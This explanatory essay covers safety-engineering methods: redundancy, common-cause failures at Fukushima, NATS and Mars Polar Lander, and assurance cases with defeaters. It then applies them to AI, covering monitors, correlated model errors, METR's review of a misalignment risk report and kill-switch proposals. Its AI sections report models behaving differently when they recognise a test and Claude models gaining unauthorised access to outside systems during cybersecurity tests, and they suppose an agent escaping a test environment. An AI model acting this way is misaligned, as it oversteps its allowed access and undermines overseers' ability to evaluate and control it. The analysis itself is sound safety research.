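Even there, the protection depended on how complete the list of hazards was. In September 2008, an electrical fault released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, at a flow well above the worst case in an earlier risk analysis.

Even a modest trip, one that fails on 1 demand in 100, reduces the pressure vessel's rupture rate from about once in ten years to about once in 1,000 years.

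Evidence is also much easier to obtain for a trip than for the control system. Testing the trip's program on a bench takes about a month. The owner would need 460,000 years of operation without a failure to show with 99% confidence that the control system alone would keep ruptures to one in 100,000 years.

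## Judging the complete system

With a computerised trip and a simple pressure switch, each opening its own vent valve, the pressure vessel is now calculated to rupture from excess pressure about once in 122,000 years, which meets the limit of once in 100,000. This result holds only if no single event stops both trips more often than the calculation allows, the parts do no harm when they act together, and the engineers have found every way the vessel can burst. Each of these assumptions has proved false in accidents involving systems whose parts mostly worked.

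### Eleven generators out of twelve

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake struck off the Japanese coast near the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (National Research Council, 2014) describes what happened next. The three running reactors shut down automatically. The shaking cut the plant off from the grid, but the emergency diesel generators started within about a minute. Cooling was working normally when the tsunami arrived, about 41 minutes after the earthquake.

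Tokai University (2025) lists 12 emergency generators at the site, 11 of which stopped. If each generator had a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed, independently of the others, the chance of losing 11 of the 12 would have been about 1 in 10²¹.

TEPCO's *Additional examination of station black-out due to tsunami*, an analysis by the plant's owner, explains how the water did this. Most of the generators and their switchgear were in the basements of the turbine buildings. Many of the generators relied on seawater pumps for cooling, which stood 6 to 9 metres lower than the ground around the reactors. The pumps failed first. When a generator's cooling pump stops, a protective circuit shuts the generator down a minute later, and at least one generator in Unit 2 probably stopped this way. Elsewhere, water reached the switchgear. Unit 5's two generators had no flood marks but also stopped. At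 Unit 1, workers had opened a protective door for a scheduled job and left it open when they evacuated after the earthquake.

The generator that survived, at Unit 6, was air-cooled and stood above the flood. Unit 2 also had an air-cooled generator, on the ground floor of a separate building, but lost that supply too because the switchgear was in the building's basement.

Some experts have argued that the earthquake, not the tsunami, disabled the generators. TEPCO found that equipment further along the water's path generally failed later, which supports the flood explanation, and the NRA, Japan's nuclear regulator, concluded that flooding disabled one of Unit 1's two emergency power systems. The dispute matters little for judging redundancy, because either way one event stopped nearly all the generators. But if the danger was a broken fuel pump, the generators were reasonably independent of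 each other. Sakharov argues that independence is never a property of a part by itself, and that engineers have to assess it for a particular accident.

### Two computers and one flight plan

NATS, the company that controls air traffic over Britain, had two computers for processing flight plans. They were in separate rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds. But according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), they ran the same software on the same type of hardware.

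On 28 August 2023 the system received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The airline's plan included a waypoint with the code DVL, for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. A European system had added Deauville in France, which has the same code. The software was looking for the point where the flight would leave British airspace. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan, then accepted Deauville because "DVL" was. But the DVL in that plan was Devil's Lake, so the flight appeared to leave British airspace long before entering it. The primary computer disconnected itself to avoid sending controllers false data. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too, about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

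The shutdown worked as a safety measure. NATS found no safety incidents caused by the failure that day. But staff entering plans by hand could process only about 60 an hour, compared with the usual 800 in busy periods, so NATS had to restrict flights. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million.

The system had processed over 15 million flight plans in almost five years without this problem. By the formula for failure-free tests, that record supports a failure rate below 1 in 3.3 million plans at 99% confidence. At about 3 million plans a year, that limit still allows roughly one such failure a year.

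NATS had described the correct treatment of duplicate waypoints in a design document, but the manufacturer left it out of the code by mistake. The review panel expected both companies' tests to cover what the document specified. NATS stresses that the flight plan had to combine six unusual features, and that nobody can test every combination. The panel's argument is better, because testers only needed to check a rule that was already written down, without foreseeing the flight from Los Angeles.

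The manufacturer also agreed in hindsight that the backup should not have been able to receive data that had just stopped the primary. Both companies explained that the backup was mainly meant for hardware failures. In a safety argument, it would have been fair to count it as protection against those failures, but not against software mistakes.

### Putting a number on shared causes

No single plant can measure its own beta factor accurately, so nuclear regulators pool their records of common-cause failures. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, runs an international database of these failures, and the American regulator keeps its own. Estimates of the beta factor from such records are usually between 1% and 10%, a range that includes the vessel's 5%.

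These databases are the best evidence available for ordinary shared causes, such as a wrong calibration or a bad batch of parts. They are a poor guide to a flood at a particular site, because a rare event that disables everything contributes very little to an average over hundreds of plants. Sakharov's paper on the Large Hadron Collider, from November 2026, uses a formula that keeps such events separate:

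chance that both barriers fail = q + (1 − q) × q₁ × q₂

Here q is the chance that a shared cause defeats both barriers when they are needed, and q₁ and q₂ are their chances of failing separately. If q is 0.00005, the formula gives the same result for the vessel's two channels as a beta factor of 5%. Sakharov offers the formula as an illustration and gives no measured values for the collider.

With a beta factor, the calculated likelihood of shared failures falls whenever the owner buys better valves. Sakharov's formula does not require this, which makes it more realistic for floods and fires. Suppose a severe frost blocks both of the vessel's vent outlets with ice and freezes the line to the control system's pressure sensor. The frost causes the loss of control and disables both trips. If this happens once in 10,000 years, the vessel ruptures ten times as often as its limit allows, and testing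 the trips in mild weather would not reveal the problem.

Software can calculate the effect of a shared cause of failure once someone has identified it. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that does this for cases such as debris from a burst engine hitting several parts of an aircraft. The program treats all faults as independent unless the engineer defines a common cause for them. If the engineer forgets a common cause such as frost, the result is therefore the same as if frost had been proved harmless.

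### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost contact with its Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, shortly before it was due to land. The spacecraft had sensors in its legs to detect the ground, so that the software could switch off the descent engines. But when the legs unfolded, about 1,500 metres up, the movement could produce a brief false signal, which the software would store. When the software began to act on the sensors at 40 metres, the stored signal would have made it switch off the engines at once. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 22 metres a second, nine times the intended speed.

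A review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory judged this the most probable cause but could not be certain, because the lander sent no data during its descent. Engineers knew from tests that unfolding legs could produce false signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. A test of the whole lander could have revealed the problem, but the sensors were miswired, and the team did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring.

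If the board is right, the legs unfolded properly, the sensors reacted as such sensors do, and the software met its written requirements. A spare computer running the same program would also have switched off the engines.

A similar failure happened at Fukushima's Unit 1. Its isolation condenser cooled the reactor without pumps by condensing steam in a tank of water. Its valves were designed to close if their control circuits lost power, a safe response to a possible pipe break. When the flood cut the power, this logic shut down the condenser, and the reactor lost essentially all its cooling. The operators at first assumed the condenser was still working, because their instruments had lost power too.

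At NATS, the message-forwarding system kept each flight plan in its queue until the flight-plan computer had processed it. Each time engineers reconnected the two, the forwarding system resent the same plan and the flight-plan computer stopped again. Both machines were working as designed. NATS's engineers knew each machine well, but the manufacturer had to work out how they interacted.

### Safety as a property of the whole

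In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the engineer Nancy Leveson draws on accidents like these to argue that safety is a property of the whole system and that reliable components are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. She treats safety as a problem of control. Whoever or whatever controls a process needs feedback from it, a correct picture of its state, and a way to act on it in time. In her method, analysts examine each control action to see how it could be dangerous if it is missing, comes when it should not, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long or stops too soon.

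In its 2007 report on software, the National Research Council likewise accepts that correct components can form a faulty system. It describes emergency care units where a dozen devices may be connected to one patient. Each device acts to stabilise its own measurement, such as heart rate or breathing, although these affect one another in the body.

Leveson's questions reveal a problem with the vessel. When a trip opens the vent, the pressure falls, and the control system opens the inlet to restore it. If the trip then resets itself, the vent closes while the inlet is wide open. The pressure can reach the danger level again within seconds, so each successful trip creates a new and more difficult demand. Doubling the reliability of the valves would not help. The solution is a trip that also closes the inlet and stays tripped until a person resets it.

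Reliability engineers reply that their methods never excluded such cases. A fault tree can include a wrong requirement or a harmful interaction as easily as a stuck valve, and IEC 61508 counts specification mistakes as systematic failures. On this view, the lander's software did fail, because it did not do what the spacecraft needed. This part of the dispute is largely about what "failure" means.

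Their stronger reply is that Leveson's method lists dangerous scenarios without their probabilities, so an owner who can afford either a better valve or a better alarm can't tell from the list which would prevent more accidents. Some functions are also safe only if their parts are reliable. Cooling a reactor after a shutdown, for example, depends on pumps that must run for weeks.

Both sides are right about different stages of the work. Nobody can assign a probability to an interaction that nobody has noticed, so the search Leveson recommends has to come first. Designers can remove many of the problems it finds, as with the vessel's reset, and calculating probabilities is useful for those that remain.

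### Predicted and observed accident rates

Comparing predicted accident rates with actual ones can show how much a safety analysis leaves out. NASA's managers put the risk of losing a space shuttle at 1 in 100,000 flights, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 times, and two were lost, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003.

The *Reactor Safety Study*, an influential American report from 1975, estimated that a nuclear reactor would have one core melt in about 20,000 years of operation. Some later analyses of individual plants claim one in 100,000 years or better. The world's commercial power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with three accidents that melted or destroyed a core: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

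| Predicted rate | Accidents expected | Accidents observed | Chance of at least that many if the prediction was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle: 1 in 100,000 flights | 0.001 | 2 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Shuttle: 1 in 100 flights | 1.35 | 2 | 39% |
| Reactors: 1 in 100,000 reactor-years | 0.2 | 3 | 1 in 870 |
| Reactors: 1 in 20,000 reactor-years | 1 | 3 | 8% |

The shuttle's two accidents are enough to reject the managers' figure but far too few to confirm the engineers' figure, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 550 flights to 1 in 19. The calculation also assumes that the risk stayed the same, although NASA changed the shuttle after each loss. NASA later estimated that the first flights had been about ten times as dangerous as the last.

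The result for reactors depends on which accidents one counts. One wave caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so they count as one accident here. Counting them separately would raise the total from three to five and lower its chance under the 1975 estimate from 8% to about 0.4%, but it would repeat the mistake of treating the generators as independent. One could also leave out Chernobyl, because the 1975 study examined American designs, and the two remaining accidents would then fit its estimate fairly well.

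The choice of examples is also biased, because people compare predictions with experience mostly after an accident and pay less attention to systems with equally bold predictions that have not had one yet. The comparison is still useful for rejecting extreme claims. If an industry has had three accidents in 20,000 years of operation, a claim of one accident in a million years for a similar plant needs a convincing explanation of what makes that plant different.

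The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that the Fukushima plant's probabilistic analysis had not fully evaluated some of its weaknesses, and that TEPCO and the regulators knew a large tsunami could hit the site (Japan Times, 2015). According to the National Research Council, the plant's emergency procedures considered only accidents that began inside the plant, and assumed that the control room's instruments would work. During the accident, operators read the procedures by flashlight and found that they did not apply. Events that engineers leave out of the safety analysis are likely to be missing from the training too, so staff are least prepared for them.

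### Does redundancy make people careless?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and in which one event follows another too quickly for people to step in. Adding safety devices can make matters worse because each device brings new interactions. One of his examples is the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit. Designers had added metal plates inside the reactor as a late safety measure. In 1966 one came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the fuel melted.

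In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan looked for similar cases in the American nuclear arsenal and found many near misses. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near an air base at Thule in Greenland. Such bombers monitored the base's missile-warning radar as a backup in case its communications failed. If the crash had destroyed the radar or set off a nuclear explosion, commanders could have mistaken it for a Soviet attack. Sagan later described how redundancy changes behaviour. People take less care when they know others are also watching, and organisations take greater risks because they feel protected.

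Researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied "high-reliability organisations", which seemed to do much better than Perrow's theory suggested. On American aircraft carriers, planes land within a minute or so of each other on a crowded deck, with few serious accidents. The researchers found that several people check each landing and that even junior sailors may stop one. Crews train constantly, report their own mistakes and let whoever knows most about a problem take the lead. In the organisations they studied, overlapping duties made people more careful.

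Neither side's evidence is conclusive. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, so it could not show that others with the same habits avoid accidents. Few companies can afford to train as aircraft carriers do. Sagan also found dangerous incidents in an organisation that looked highly reliable from outside. But Perrow's theory is hard to refute, since a long period without an accident may only mean that one has yet to happen. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has argued that even Three Mile Island, Perrow's main example, had ordinary causes. A similar incident had occurred at another plant, and the warning did not reach the operators.

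Bloomfield and Rushby call the two views complementary, and the accidents in this section support that. In World Nuclear News' *Complacency contributed to Fukushima accident, says Amano*, the head of the IAEA blames a widespread belief in Japan that such an accident was "simply unthinkable". Yet Fukushima's staff improvised well. They powered instruments with vehicle batteries, and by the next morning they had connected Unit 5 to the surviving generator at Unit 6. At NATS, staff kept the airspace safe by hand, but the engineers followed their rules for calling in help so closely that they waited more than four hours to contact the manufacturer, which then needed about 30 minutes to find a solution.

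Suppose having two trips makes the vessel's manager feel safe enough to have the valves tested every two years instead of every year. Each channel's hardware then fails twice as often when needed, and the vessel ruptures about once in 69,000 years instead of 122,000. It no longer meets the requirement, but it is still far safer than with the computerised trip alone, which would allow a rupture every 5,000 years. Redundancy would have to cause much worse behaviour than this to do more harm than good. Sagan's warning matters more for a system that already has several backups, where one more adds little protection.

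### A verdict on the vessel

People who write a safety argument want the system to pass, and they tend to notice the evidence in its favour. To counter this, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), requires a systematic search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. The team records them in the safety case, much as engineers log hazards, and can also write a countercase arguing that the system is unsafe. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that the method also uses side claims, which state assumptions or give further justification.

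The vessel's assessor first writes down the top claim, which is that with the present gas, inlet and control program, the vessel ruptures at most once in 100,000 years, from any cause. The assessor then writes a separate claim for each backup or shutdown, with the conditions under which that claim holds.

| Protection | Credit claimed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Computerised trip | Fails on at most 1 demand in 500 | Same program as in the test; demands like those in the test; valve and its opening time tested every year |
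| Pressure switch | At most a 1 in 100 chance that its design is imperfect; hardware fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000 | Own connection to the vessel; own vent valve; tested every year |
| The two together | At most 5% of hardware failures shared | Separate outlets; different people test them on different days |
| Red button | None | The operator is too slow in a fast emergency, and the button opens the same valves |

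The next step is to search for defeaters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) explains that a defeater can attack a claim, the evidence or the reasoning between them. The claim about the vessel could be false because the wall corrodes. The evidence on how often the control system fails could be unreliable if operators did not log every incident. Multiplying the two trips' failure probabilities without considering frost leaves a gap in the reasoning.

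The team has to resolve every defeater before the case is complete. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to AI, says the team can refute a defeater with evidence or accept it as a residual doubt. If the defeater turns out to be true, the team has to change the argument or the system. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasons, assumptions and possible consequences for each defeater. These records matter most for dismissed defeaters, because a later reviewer can use them to check the decision and reopen it if conditions change.

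| Defeater | What the assessor finds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Frost blocks both vents | True: both outlets can ice up | Heat the outlets and the sensor line, with an alarm if the heating fails |
| The trip resets while the inlet is open | True | Close the inlet and require a reset by hand |
| More than 5% of hardware failures are shared | Nobody can rule it out | Recalculate with 20% |
| The control system fails more often than once in ten years | The plant's records are too short to tell | Recalculate with once in five years |
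| The wall corrodes | Outside the calculation | Needs its own evidence |

With the two less favourable figures, excess pressure ruptures the vessel about once in 22,000 years. The design that seemed to meet its requirement now misses it by a factor of almost five, although no part has become worse. Better estimates are unlikely to remove this shortfall, because the plant would need thousands of years of records to establish a beta factor of 5%.

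A bursting disc could close the gap. Suppose the owner fits one with its own heated outlet, and it opens nine times out of ten when both trips have failed. Even with the unfavourable figures, and assuming a wrong pressure limit would still defeat all three devices, the vessel would rupture from excess pressure about once in 155,000 years. The nine-in-ten figure is modest enough for records of similar discs to support it.

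This uses up almost two-thirds of the permitted rupture rate. The remainder allows at most one rupture in 280,000 years from the corroded wall and all other causes combined. Inspectors can measure the wall and calculate how long it will stay thick enough, but they may miss the thinnest spot. Proving the 280,000-year figure from experience would take about 1.3 million vessel-years without a rupture. The assessor also cannot prove that the list of hazards is complete.

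The assessor should therefore reject the top claim as the owner wrote it, but can accept a narrower one, that with the disc, the heated outlets and the manual reset, excess pressure ruptures the vessel less than once in 100,000 years. The safety case should list the wall as an open doubt and give a date for the next inspection. A regulator could reasonably let the plant run on these terms if the owner keeps people out of the yard while the vessel is under pressure. The approval should end if the owner replaces the compressor, changes the control program or tests the valves less often.

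## Applying the same tests to AI systems

Suppose the vessel's owner replaces the control program with an AI model trained on years of plant data to set the inlet valve. Nobody can explain each of its decisions, but the safety argument barely changes, because the owner claims only that the model loses control no more than once in five years, and the trips and the bursting disc respond to the pressure whatever the model does. Now suppose the whole plant is run by an AI agent, a model that takes actions on a computer as well as answering questions. The agent plans the maintenance, orders the valves and proposes set points. No gauge measures whether a maintenance plan is dangerous, so the owner has to trust the agent itself.

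### Safe use of AI and safe AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, distinguish "safe use of AI" from "safe AI". In safe use, the AI is an untrusted part, and something outside it, ideally conventional software backed by strong evidence, checks its output or limits what it can do. In safe AI, developers try to make the model itself trustworthy, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider "intrinsically difficult". They think the choice depends largely on how much of the system is AI.

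| System | What the AI does | What can check it from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Perception and some decisions | Conventional software, or a different AI if the guard also has to see |
| System built for one purpose, such as logistics | The central task | Guards designed around known hazards |
| Thin wrapper around a language model | Almost everything | Usually another AI, though conventional software can check some tasks |
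| General-purpose agent | Most work a person does at a computer | Often nothing reliable, because nobody can specify a correct result |

A guard is worth having if checking a result is simpler than producing it. This is true of mathematical proofs, which a small program can check, but no such program exists for a legal letter or a market analysis. A second AI can review the letter, but then the safety argument also needs evidence that the second AI is reliable. Safe use in its strong form is therefore unavailable for many tasks when a language model does most of the task.

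An owner who cannot check whether an agent's work is right can still restrict what it touches, for example by limiting its spending and not connecting it to the plant's valves. Each restriction makes the agent less useful, so the owner will be tempted to relax it. Restrictions also do little to prevent harm from a system that works as intended, such as a research assistant that helps a criminal find weaknesses in other people's computers.

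Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers should stop trying to align models (give them the intended aims and limits) and should instead build systems that use AI safely. This is good advice for a car or a pressure vessel. But by their own analysis, general-purpose agents have no dependable outside check, so a safety argument for them has to include some evidence about the model, even if that evidence is weak.

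In their other 2025 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby complained that none of the company and national AI safety frameworks they had examined mentioned guards or layers of protection. The frameworks proposed adjusting the model instead, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has since covered such protections in its *Risk Report* (2026), including automated monitoring, isolated test environments and programs that block dangerous actions.

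### A usage profile that keeps changing

The engineer who built a usage profile for the vessel had plant logs and a short list of operations to work from. Aviation regulators also require software to have a defined use. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the US regulator certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft.

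Bloomfield and Rushby divide safety engineering into eight steps. The first five run from describing the system's surroundings to checking that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. These are difficult for the developer of a foundation model, a general model that other companies build into their products, because the developer knows neither the product nor its surroundings. The next two steps, specifying how the system works and verifying it, are difficult because nobody understands a learned model in enough detail. The eighth step, the safety case, depends on the other seven.

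Even a profile drawn from millions of real conversations soon goes out of date, because users find new purposes for a model and its developer replaces it every few months. An agent's actions also determine what it faces next, so one unusual step early in a long task can lead to a situation that no test covered. Some users look for inputs that make a model misbehave and then share them, which can make a rare input common within a day. A similar shift in inputs, towards more compressor surges, made the trip's program unacceptable at plant B.

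An AI model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas the trip responds to a simulated pressure reading in its bench test exactly as it does to a real one. Anthropic lists such behaviour by models among the limitations of its own argument and says it may be more common than the company believes.

### Achiam and Byrnes on specifications

Joshua Achiam, who became head of mission alignment at OpenAI, thinks AI developers should adopt the safety practices of other engineering fields. In 2021 he said that many people worried about AI catastrophe rejected these practices, and called this one of the dumbest mistakes a group of smart people had ever made. In 2022 he called for hundreds of pages of documentation setting out specific behaviours and "acceptable error tolerances" for each area of use.

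Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, answers him in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Byrnes used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor package for a probe that flew through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each part had to do and in what conditions. They used models to predict its performance from the properties of its components, and compared the measurements from every test with those predictions. The probe's sensor had to work the first time, in a place where nobody could test it, and it did.

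Byrnes asks how anyone would do this for an AGI that founds and runs an innovative company. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written a specification for its cloud computing business, because that kind of business did not exist. Much of the value of such an AGI would come from doing things its owners had not thought of.

Byrnes thinks that if developers specify only what an AGI must not do, such as break the law, a capable system that follows the letter of the rules will find loopholes, however many rules there are. If developers could make it follow the spirit of the rules, one rule against doing bad things would be enough, but nobody yet knows how to show that a system will reliably follow the spirit of a rule.

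His conclusion is closer to Achiam's than this suggests. He regards the engineers' practices as the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time in a new situation. He says he does not know how to apply them to AGI, but thinks somebody has to find out.

One reader of the essay proposed the smaller goal of high reliability on narrow tasks, such as a 99.99% success rate at resisting certain kinds of attack. Byrnes compared this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. Testers can measure the car's reliability on the track, but they need to understand how it works to predict how it will perform in the rain.

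Achiam's method suits products whose results somebody can judge. A company that sells a model for answering questions about medicines can list the errors it tolerates and count the others in a sample of answers. Byrnes's objection becomes stronger as agents work longer on more open-ended tasks. An assessor could ask the developer for ten examples of results it would count as failures. If the developer's staff disagree about most of them, any failure rate it quotes means very little.

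### Estimating how often a model misbehaves

Some developers have tried to estimate rates of bad behaviour before release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to each test question. The highest probability in a sample grows predictably with the sample's size, so they can extend the trend to larger samples. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. The method assumes that users' questions resemble the test questions, the same condition that Ladkin and Littlewood set for statistical tests of software.

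Researchers at OpenAI described another approach in December 2025. They take real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, delete the last reply and have a new model write a replacement. This makes the test much closer to actual use and gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. The approach works less well for agents, because a recorded conversation cannot show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

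A large company could collect samples of the size needed. Showing with 99% confidence that a behaviour occurs in fewer than one conversation in a million takes 4.6 million conversations with no case found, or twice as many if the detection program misses half the cases. But if a model has 100 million conversations a day, a behaviour that occurs in one conversation in a million still occurs 100 times a day.

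An incident rate can depend more on how many records were searched than on how many incidents were found. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) from tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same three incidents and one more, or one per 120 million.

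Neither figure measures how often the models would do this for customers. In all four cases, the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The most useful denominator would be the number of times a model was in that position, which is probably much smaller than 141,000.

### METR's verdict on a risk report

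In an August 2026 report, Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July. The report is structured as a safety argument with eight main claims. Anthropic claims, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. It also claims that its list of threats is sufficient.

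Anthropic supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, how it trained its current models, and its tests of them. It judges the misalignment "unlikely" on two of these and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two. Combining all four to reach "very unlikely" is reasonable only if they would not all mislead for the same reason. If models behave better when they recognise a test, the evidence from earlier models and the tests of current ones could both be wrong. Anthropic also expresses likelihood in words, whereas the vessel's argument uses numbers, so nobody can compare the result with a tolerable accident rate.

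On 20 October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

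METR thus accepted the conclusion but not most of the argument for it. Limited capability works like a condition of use, and it stops holding when the company trains a more capable model. That model would need better evidence from safeguards and training, the two areas METR found weak.

METR's reviewers also had less power and less information than the regulators who examined the EPR reactor. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in the process. British regulators could have refused to approve the EPR, whereas METR could not have stopped Anthropic from using the models.

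Two other reviews concern the risk that AI automates research and development, including research on AI itself. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. For the August report, Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

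### Models that fail together

Developers often use one model to check another, or several to vote. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 350 models to test whether they make different mistakes. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each picked at random among three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

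The 60% counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a beta factor. It shows how often a vote would fail to reveal a shared mistake, but not how often models make one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that models acting as judges favour models that resemble them. The AI-written programs in the repeated launch interceptor experiment likewise failed together more often than chance would explain.

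Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in one task in 10,000, and a monitoring model misses one in 100 of the harmful actions in a test set. Multiplying the two rates gives one undetected harmful action in a million tasks. But if a blind spot shared by both models accounts for a fifth of the agent's real harmful actions, and the monitor misses all of those, the rate rises to about one in 48,000 tasks. A handwritten test set may contain none of these cases, because its author could include only actions they recognised as harmful.

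Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diversity makes a system more reliable, but say the improvement is very difficult to quantify. They therefore think diversity does more for safety than for confidence in the safety argument. An owner may sensibly install a second model as a monitor while claiming very little for it in the safety argument.

Layers of different kinds can share causes of failure too. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai (2025) compared seven techniques for aligning AI against seven ways such techniques can fail, to see how far the techniques fail in the same ways. They reasoned about the techniques but did not measure how often the techniques fail together, so their comparison can suggest where to look for shared causes but cannot supply a beta factor.

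The incidents at Anthropic show how few layers of protection may be left in practice. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions, so isolation from the internet was the main barrier, and the misconfiguration removed it. The same outside partner built the tests in all four incidents, so they are closer to one failure with a shared cause than to four independent failures.

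Anthropic's later search also had two stages, and an incident had to pass both to be found. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access in the 481 million transcripts and passed 9.2 million, about 2%, to Claude for review. Claude never saw incidents that the scan missed, so the stages were not redundant and their misses added up. If each stage misses 5% of the incidents that reach it, the whole search misses almost 10%. The second stage also used a Claude model to judge Claude models, and shared blind spots are most likely in that kind of pairing.

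### Kill switches in law

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

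Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from such a model, and that defying an emergency shutdown order could cost them up to $20 million a day. The companies would also have to report incidents, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill was still in committee in mid-September.

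California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. Such orders direct state agencies, and imposing a general duty on companies would normally require a law. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists the order among several recent American proposals.

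The British government has rejected calls for an AI kill switch. In early September, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). The Cabinet Office answered that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI*). Its reason was that blocking a model inside Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere or if others developed similar ones, according to a BBC report repeated by Slashdot (2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*).

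In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, applied similar reasoning to all AI legislation. He told the BBC that it was not something any one country could pass, and warned that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin (2026), *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). The government is right that a British switch could not stop a model running in another country, but it could still protect a British hospital or power grid from a model that has access to its computers.

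### Where someone can cut off an AI system

Feldgoise and colleagues explain that a kill switch can work at several levels, from the chips and buildings that run a model to the software and networks through which it acts. The owner of each level has technical control of its switch and may not be the model's developer. At each level, the action can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

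The right level of shutdown depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can cut off the criminal's access and leave everyone else connected. If an agent has escaped from a test environment without its operator noticing, several owners may have to act together. Whoever orders the shutdown therefore has to find the source of the incident, choose the least disruptive action that will stop it, contact the owner and check that the action worked.

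Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, suggests building the switch into the chips. Hall reports in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) that each data-centre chip would need a keep-alive signal from the authorities, perhaps every minute, and would stop without it. The design fails safe, like the vessel's vent valve, because a cut cable or dead transmitter stops the chips.

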